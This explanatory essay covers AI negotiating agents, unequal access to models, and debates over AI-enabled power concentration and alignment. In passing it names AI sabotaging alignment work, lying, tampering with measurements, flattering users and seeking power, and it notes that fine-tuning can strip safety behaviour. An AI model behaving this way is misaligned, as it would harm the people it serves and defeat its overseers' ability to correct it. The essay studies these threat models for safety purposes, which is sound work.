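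The 14% that Zhu and colleagues describe as lost earnings is a fall in the sale price, and profit falls by a larger percentage. A dealer who buys a car for $8,000 and sells it for $10,000 makes $2,000. If a weak AI sells the car for 14% less, the dealer makes only $600.

The weakest models also ignored their instructions. One small model went over its user's budget about 12% of the time. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. But the experiment was a simulation in which another AI estimated the wholesale costs, and today's cheap models are far better than the weak ones it tested.

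In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AIs traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee first told an AI interviewer what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how they would like to bargain. Each person's AI had $100 to spend and traded for a week without consulting its user. The AIs made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then swapped the goods.

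Anthropic secretly ran three more copies of the market. In two of the four, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so switching from a Haiku seller and Opus buyer to an Opus seller and Haiku buyer would raise the price by about a quarter. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

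People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so some may have sensed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

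The participants were colleagues trading cheap items in a friendly market, so few had reason to look closely at their deals. Still, the result suggests that users can't be relied on to abandon a poor representative, because a buyer sees the price she paid but not the price a better negotiator would have got.

Equal models might not produce equal results either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a study in which people wrote instructions for AI agents to negotiate for them. The outcomes varied more than when humans negotiated directly, apparently because the instructions reflected differences between the people who wrote them. Anthropic found less of this effect in its own market, where telling an AI to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

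The most capable model doesn't always get the best deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. Within one company's range, the more capable model took more of the gains. But when the three companies' best models faced one another, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's kept 48%. People choosing a representative would therefore need to know how it bargains as well as how capable it is, and general test scores wouldn't measure its bargaining.

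### How unequal access is in late 2026

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of inequality in access to AI agents: whether people can use one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The gap in quality is fairly small when measured in time, since the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best proprietary ones.

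Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in the skills needed to attack and defend computer systems, which could matter to a person whose AI has to protect her accounts.

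Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones on long tasks. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. But open models are cheaper. In September, the best of them cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored only three points lower on a broad index.

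These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may give selected customers access before the public. If a company had three months' private use of a model, it would be about six months ahead of a person with the best open-weight model. A delay of the same length matters more when progress is faster.

The gap in how many copies each can run is much larger. Downloading a model is free, but running thousands of copies takes chips, electricity and engineers. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A person might have the same model as one of these companies but run one copy while the company runs a million. There are smaller gaps among ordinary users, because more expensive plans offer stronger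 reasoning or faster answers.

Sharp and colleagues point out that extra copies of an AI can bring steeply diminishing returns if they are all alike, because they tend to produce the same ideas. A team gains more from its size when its members have different tools and tasks. Large organisations can afford the engineers to build such teams.

### A guaranteed minimum

A government could guarantee every citizen an AI agent of at least a certain quality, an idea Sharp and colleagues discuss as universal basic agency. On this view, people need an agent for almost any plan they have, much as they need an income, so everyone is entitled to a good one even if others have better. The state could run a public agent or pay for private ones.

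Giving every citizen's AI more computing power would help most with tasks that have a clear end point. Once an AI has correctly completed a claim for housing benefit, a thousand times more computing power can't improve it. But in a contest such as a lawsuit, the outcome depends on the gap in computing power between the two sides. If the state doubles the computing power of every citizen's AI and companies double theirs too, people get better service but are no more likely to beat a company in court.

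Redistributing computing power could narrow the gap directly, but it might take resources from projects that benefit everyone. A single public provider might leave people dependent on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post saw a worse danger, that the government could reasonably insist that every representative put the law above its user, and then rewrite the law to give itself control. Another commenter replied that the powerful aren't a single group, and that rival parties with good AI of their own would try to protect the system from one another, or at least compete to corrupt it.

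Another remedy is to match agents of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions credentials that would let a person's agent deal only with such agents. That could work in a second-hand market like Anthropic's, where there are plenty of other buyers, but it is little use against a tax office or the only local electricity supplier. The same paper also expects personal agents to weaken the hold that online platforms already have over their users. For example, an agent that compares prices across every shop need not favour the product a platform puts at the top of the page.

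### What extra intelligence is worth in one bargain

Kulveit predicts that the cheap representative would lose, but doesn't say how much. If a seller won't accept less than $80 for a coat and a buyer won't pay more than $100, they can only argue about the $20 in between. As long as the seller's AI reliably refuses anything below $80, even a brilliant opponent can't take more than that $20.

Liang and Xu found that even mid-range models rarely accept a contract that loses their side money. When the cheapest models bargained, one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate fell to 0.6% with mid-range models and to zero with the best. A decent representative may therefore avoid nearly all of the worst mistakes, and paying for the best would add little protection.

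Small losses still add up over many bargains. A household that spends 90% of its income and saves the rest would save nearly a fifth less if it paid 2% more for everything it bought. The companies selling to it would gain what it lost, so people with slightly weaker negotiators could slowly lose some of their share of wealth.

Much of the outcome also depends on things that no negotiator can change, such as how long each side can wait. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to split $100, and both lose from delay. Suppose each round of waiting cuts a deal's value by 10% for a company and by 60% for a person with rent to pay. Each side offers the other just enough that waiting would gain nothing. If the company gets x when it proposes and the person gets y when she proposes, then x = 100 − 0.4y and y = 100 − 0.9x. The company gets about $94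 if it makes the first offer and about $84 if she does, so even a perfect representative could get her no more than about $16.

With these same rates of impatience, theory predicts that the impatient buyer gets about 13% of the gains, but the AI buyers in Liang and Xu's experiment got 40%. All nine models split the gains more evenly than theory predicts. That protects the weaker side for now, but a company that noticed its AI was giving money away could train it to stop.

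A representative might also bluff. Liang and Xu found that some models got better deals when their instructions overstated how patient their side was. But the other AI in the experiment took the stated patience as fact, and a real opponent might check it.

But a representative, like an adviser, can't restore leverage its user has already lost. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what one could do for a manual worker whom robots outperform in every way.

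### Representatives in law-making

Votes are an exception to most of this, because in a democracy the poorest citizen has as many as the richest. Extra computing power doesn't change that, though it can help to persuade voters. Sharp and colleagues think agents could help ordinary citizens draft policies and run campaigns that now require paid staff. They also warn that richer groups could use swarms of agents to produce personalised propaganda or flood public consultations. A government that counts submissions would favour whoever can generate the most, so it would need to check that each one comes from a different person.

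One reader of Kulveit's essay proposed a more ambitious arrangement, a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI that argues for their values. The AIs would debate under fixed rules. This would remove the inequality between representatives inside the assembly and give them a way to settle disagreements. Companies could still use better AI to influence citizens before the debate, and whoever ran the assembly could tamper with its members. The assembly would need the kind of state that Kulveit asks for and couldn't replace it.

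People would also have to set up their representatives in time. The commenter who worried about manual workers argued that representatives will arrive either too early or too late. While AI still takes skill to use, full-time experts in companies and governments will get more out of it than everyone else. Once AI is good enough to make up for a user's lack of skill, it will also be good enough to replace most workers, who will have lost their power by then.

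This is convincing only if there is no useful period between people getting capable AI representatives and employers replacing workers. An AI might be able to explain a contract or organise a campaign for a beginner well before companies have reorganised around machines that do every job. Such a period is more likely because open-weight models lag only briefly behind the best ones, so people don't have to wait years for an affordable version of what companies have. How much people could achieve in that time depends on how quickly employers replace them, and on whether they use their representatives for politics as well as shopping.

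## Whether concentration of power needs treatment separate from alignment

Intent alignment succeeds when an AI representative faithfully serves its user, and also when an army of machines faithfully serves one general. Alignment doesn't determine who the operator is, how many copies they can run, or how much bargaining power everyone else has left.

Christiano was comparing humanity with unaligned AI, so he could leave these questions aside. Defenders of the share-preservation claim have to address them, because alignment is only one of the claim's five premises and critics have mostly attacked the other four.

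*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that even perfect alignment at one level of organisation may leave severe risks for society, because well-behaved systems can do harm through their interactions with one another and with institutions. It also criticises the idea that people could halt AI development, solve alignment once and for all, and then safely resume.

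On this view, concentration of power would remain a problem even if alignment were solved. Some philosophers go further and argue that progress on alignment can make the problem worse.

### How success at alignment could raise the risk

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that aligned AGI would itself be a catastrophic risk. His argument has four steps.

1. An intent-aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want.
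2. Because it is far more capable than any human, it may give them more power than any existing technology, including nuclear weapons.
3. Sooner or later, some operator will want to use that power to dominate other people.
4. The AGI won't resist, because an AGI that resisted its operator would not be aligned with that operator.

Friederich concludes that misuse of aligned AGI will probably, and perhaps inevitably, cause a lasting catastrophe. Even if the first operators are kind, power can corrupt them, and somebody will eventually replace them. He sees misaligned AI, by contrast, as dangerous mainly during the transition to AGI. That danger nearly disappears once developers know how to build aligned systems and do so, whereas the danger of misuse lasts as long as aligned AGI exists. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 2% a year, for example, a catastrophe would be more likely than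 not within 35 years.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, combine this argument with the more familiar fear of AI takeover in what they call the AGI alignment dilemma. An AGI with its own goals would have a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and might disempower humanity. An AGI that shared its operators' goals might help them disempower everyone else.

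A misaligned AGI would at least be hard for plotters to rely on. If a plot has 20 steps and the AI has a 90% chance of doing what the plotters want at each one, the chance that it does so at every step is about 12%. If alignment research raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, that chance rises to about 98%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and often practically impossible, with AI that nobody had aligned at all.

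### Weak points in the argument

The definition of alignment doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment as agreement between an AI's goals and those of some group. If the group is a company's board, the AI may override everyone else's interests, but the group could instead include every being whose interests matter morally, in which case none of them would be left out.

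Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough to leave humanity in charge but too unreliable to carry out a tyrant's plan. Another might pose both dangers, by helping someone with a single devastating attack and later turning on everyone.

Operators also change their minds. A statically aligned AI shares its operator's present goals but may not follow when those goals change, while a dynamically aligned AI follows every change. If a reformer became a tyrant, a dynamically aligned AI would still help, but a statically aligned one would be an obstacle. However, the statically aligned AI would also obstruct an operator who had realised that the original goals were a mistake.

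Friederich's second step matters most if the operators have an AGI that nobody else can match. Rivals with similar systems might restrain them. Friederich doubts this would last, because a hostile use of AGI could be covert and deniable, whereas a nuclear strike crosses an obvious line.

His third step assumes the yearly risk stays high enough that a catastrophe eventually happens. Suppose the risk starts at 2% a year and people learn to halve it every decade. They then have about a two in three chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever. Whether misuse is inevitable therefore depends on whether institutions get better at preventing it.

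The fourth step doesn't describe today's commercial AI very well. Companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, even from the models' designers, so these models aren't strictly intent aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider such refusals an unstable safeguard because designers can retrain the model.

### Who can use the techniques

Many AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback to align their models. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI supplies the feedback. Neither method requires the people in charge to be benevolent, so a dictator's staff could reward obedience. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

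In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity in a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and then strengthen it. The same procedure can also make the model less honest.

How dangerous these techniques are depends on who has access to the model. Someone who can only send it messages has to trick it into misbehaving. If the company lets a customer retrain the model, the customer can change how it behaves, and a small amount of further training can remove safety behaviour. Changing the model's internal activity requires deeper access. The designers have that access, as does anyone who steals the model, and everyone gets it if the company publishes the model. A government could also force the designers to work for it.

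These considerations make it plausible that alignment research helps people misuse AI, but they don't show by how much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and call their conclusion speculative. Companies also have commercial reasons to make AI obedient, so they would probably do much of this research even if safety researchers stopped.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend giving up on alignment. Suppose that without alignment research there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse, and that the research changes these to 5% and 10%. The total would fall from 22% to 15%, so the research would be well worth doing. But misuse would then account for two thirds of the remaining risk, and more research of the same sort might not reduce it.

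They therefore favour safety methods that don't give anyone finer control over an AI's goals. For example, researchers can make a model's behaviour more stable when someone tries to trick it, or restrict what an AI can do in case it disobeys. Independent risk assessments, clearer legal liability and a slower race between developers could reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse.

Friederich would rather build AGI that serves no particular operator. He compares it to a university or a constitutional court, which serves a society for generations and resists capture by powerful individuals. But someone would still have to choose its goals, and an AI designed to resist capture might also resist correction if they chose badly. Within months of writing the paper, Friederich came to think that people may have to slow AGI development radically for the transition to go well.

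### Critics who expect some humans to stay in power

The debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* also raised the issue of concentration of power. Greenblatt argued that people with aligned AI would refuse arrangements that stripped them of control, but he accepts that few people may keep control. He told a commenter that a typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. He also finds it plausible that conflict during the transition could kill more than half of all people, even without misalignment. This wouldn't be total disempowerment, because some humans would still hold power afterwards.

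Greenblatt worries that some humans will use AI to seize power. He thinks this is a different danger from the one *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, and he expects it to need substantially different remedies.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, found the paper's argument about concentration of power more convincing than the rest. He agreed that society probably serves people's interests partly because it needs their work and thought. But if that need disappeared, he expected a few humans or misaligned AI to benefit, and he wasn't convinced that aligned AI would leave every human powerless.

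He identified three conditions that make total disempowerment less likely: AI doesn't lie or tamper with measurements on a large scale, it doesn't get strong property rights before people are confident that it is aligned, and nobody starts a war that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources. While these conditions hold, owners can see what their AI is doing and redirect it. Politicians could also win votes by objecting if the state built golden statues of AI gods while people starved.

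Roger asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and AI ended up settling the stars for purposes that no human shared. One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions failing completely, because competition would push people to give AI decision-making power in practice, regardless of the law. The reply answers part of Roger's objection but doesn't give the story he asked for.

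### Davidson's case that gradual disempowerment is less likely

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power. His estimate for gradual disempowerment covers only scenarios in which researchers have solved alignment and all humans still lose power. He counts a slow loss of influence that leaves an elite in charge as concentration of power. He spent only a couple of days on the question and calls his notes very rough.

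His economic argument is that income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, companies could keep making more AIs until wages fell close to the cost of running one. A government could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

His political argument is that only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these people would have truthful advisers to warn them, and they would deal with one another often enough to have reasons to keep agreements. In the worst case, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then claim the resources those systems had won. But the bunker would not protect anyone else, and Davidson accepts that his arguments point towards a significant concentration of power.

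He also tried to make the best case for the opposing view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. No government will let another country's AI inspect its training data, so no bloc's AI can verify that the others will keep their promises. Meanwhile, many people choose AI that flatters them and ignore warnings from the few who prefer the truth. Those few could use strategy-stealing to keep their small share of wealth, perhaps less than 1%. But it wouldn't help them if everyone votes on how to use the stars, because a minority can't copy a strategy that depends on being the majority.

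Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still did not consider it a major risk. He expects companies to want truthful AI for their own use, and he thinks an AI trained to be truthful on questions people can check may well be truthful on other questions too.

He takes partial misalignment more seriously, because AI could waste most of humanity's resources without seeking power. But he doubts this would last. If the systems are fairly well aligned, millions of copies could work on improving alignment. If they are badly misaligned, they may sabotage that work, and the danger is again the familiar one of AI seeking power for itself.

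Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he compares keeping humans in charge of important decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. If AI served people's interests more competently than they could themselves, refusing its help might reduce their real control over what happens. He would want strong evidence of alignment first. Even then, it would matter whose interests the AI served, because an AI that worked faithfully for a small elite would also count as aligned.

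### A few humans in control, or none

Kulveit thinks Davidson assumes too readily that the people at the top of an institution control it. His example is Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name. Centuries ago, kings had a large say in setting these taxes and could spend the revenue, but the king now has almost no say in either. Kulveit thinks AI could similarly collect income in people's names while they have little influence over how it is used.

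A reader objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and subsequent kings gave way partly because they could see what might happen to them. The reader thought this looked more like some countries falling to AI by force and others surrendering. The objection weakens Kulveit's example, but institutions can still outgrow the people who nominally head them.

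Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it decides. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

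One of Kulveit's co-authors described how leaders could knowingly give up control. Each accepts a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and pursues its own goals. The more leaders accept, the harder it is for the others to compete without a similar deal. Davidson thought this was misalignment, since an aligned AI would continue to represent its owner's interests. The co-author disagreed, because people might choose to build power-seeking AI even if they knew how to build something better.

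Greenblatt, Roger and Davidson therefore see a separate problem in which a few humans rule everyone else, while Kulveit and his co-authors fear that no human will be in control. The first outcome could lead to the second. Friederich imagines a dictator who uses aligned AI to consolidate power, lets it act more and more independently because this is efficient, and eventually loses control of it.

### Remedies that pull in different directions

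A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about the other. A law requiring every company to have a human manager might slow the replacement of people by AI, but a billionaire could comply by managing a thousand automated companies. Conversely, giving courts and legislators the best AI could stop one group from pulling ahead, but they might come to depend on it.

80,000 Hours lists several remedies aimed at human rulers. AI companies and governments could write contracts that keep either side from gaining too much influence over the other. Companies could build data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more countries could run AI. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would make it harder for insiders to conspire.

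These measures wouldn't keep people involved in decisions. Kulveit and his co-authors want to preserve human influence over the economy, culture and the state, partly by limiting how much AI replaces people. Davidson thinks keeping AI from replacing people would probably be a mistake once there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned.

As a different protection, he suggests that the government tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Citizens would then have their own income, and politicians wouldn't have to vote for new payments every year. This could prevent poverty, but a future government could still change the law or confiscate the investments.

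Other measures reduce one danger but worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, for example, that publishing powerful models spreads access and helps independent safety researchers, but also gives more people the chance to misuse the models.

People also disagree about when to act. Davidson thinks society can mostly wait to address gradual disempowerment until it begins, because people will understand it better by then and have powerful AI to help. He also expects that if everyone is losing power, everyone will want to stop it. He considers coups more urgent because they may be impossible to stop once the danger is obvious.

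His case for waiting is weaker if ordinary people are losing power and their leaders are gaining it. The leaders would then have the least reason to stop the process, while everyone else's leverage was disappearing.

### Whether today's distribution is worth preserving

Power is already very unequal. 80,000 Hours reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men own around $1 trillion. At $3 a day, 800 million people would together live on $876 billion a year, less than those three men own. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and they would gain little from a promise to preserve their present share of political power.

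But power is also dispersed in a way that may be worth keeping. No country produces more than about a quarter of the world's output, and no company produces even 1%. A government can do terrible things to its own people, but it can't make every important decision for the whole world.

People can value this dispersion without wanting to preserve anyone's exact share. A rule that kept every group's influence constant would have prevented women from winning the vote. Keeping shares fixed would therefore be a poor goal even if aligned AI could achieve it. A better goal is to keep it possible for people to challenge those in power and correct their mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

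There is also a case for concentrated power. A single AI developer would have no competitors and so less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers, and fewer people would have access to dangerous technology. Completely secure rulers might have less reason to persecute critics, and could afford to make everyone rich. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to gain such power could be extremely dangerous, and that regulation and agreements between countries could reduce many of the same risks. It considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear.

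Some people would accept a concentration of power if a democracy held it. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter argued that an American victory in the AI race would be less likely to concentrate power than a Chinese one, because the United States has a strong tradition of individual rights. Another replied that how a country treated the rest of the world would depend more on its needs and the size of its advantage than on which country it was. Even if the United States remained a perfect democracy, about 96% of the world's people would have no vote in it.

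*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration of power isn't a catastrophe by itself, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the power would cause harm and why people couldn't correct it. 80,000 Hours partly answers this by arguing that people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and that those who start with good intentions have little reason to keep their promises once nobody can remove them. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. AI could make such a regime harder to end by preserving a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

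### What separate treatment has come to mean

In 2026, Stead and Hobbs proposed a three-part definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration. AI helps one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it.

This definition is demanding. A company that became immensely rich but left everyone else's rights intact wouldn't meet it, nor would a dictatorship that collapsed after five years. If "a majority of people" means most of the world, even a permanent coup in the United States wouldn't meet it unless the new rulers also dominated other countries. 80,000 Hours similarly reserves the term for a world where a small number of people make all the important decisions, and treats control of a single government as a possible step towards it.

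The definition doesn't require a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote, and the winner is whoever offers them the most material benefits. The voters are getting rich, so they don't object while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This could count as extreme concentration of power if it became permanent.

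But if the small group has to be human, these definitions would exclude a future in which no human had control. Researchers who use them could then overlook Kulveit's concern unless it had its own category.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full-time, and of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but puts takeover by power-seeking AI first. It advises most people to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly, because careless work could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power.

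There are good reasons to put alignment first. If a powerful AI pursues its own goals, it hardly matters who was supposed to control it. Many protections against human rulers, including AI tools for auditors and AI representatives for individuals, also depend on the AI being trustworthy. Some precautions, such as audits for hidden goals, help with both alignment and concentration of power.

Some people question this order. A commenter on *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the 80,000 Hours article, thought concentration of power was at least as great a risk as AI takeover, and wasn't sure that the earlier focus on misalignment had held up. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another commenter put the chance of some combination of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40%, compared with 10% for a direct AI takeover after precautions.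 These are personal guesses, and they don't show which problem an extra researcher could do more about.

Timing is a better reason to work on both problems at once. 80,000 Hours points out that someone might be discouraged from using an AI to seize power by the fear that it could turn on them, and solving alignment would remove that fear. If one company solved alignment while it alone had the most capable AI, other people would have little time to agree on limits to its power.

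Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest two changes that wouldn't delay alignment research much. Papers that introduce an alignment technique would include a short assessment of how malicious people could use it, and safety tests would routinely check whether a system's own designers could misuse it.
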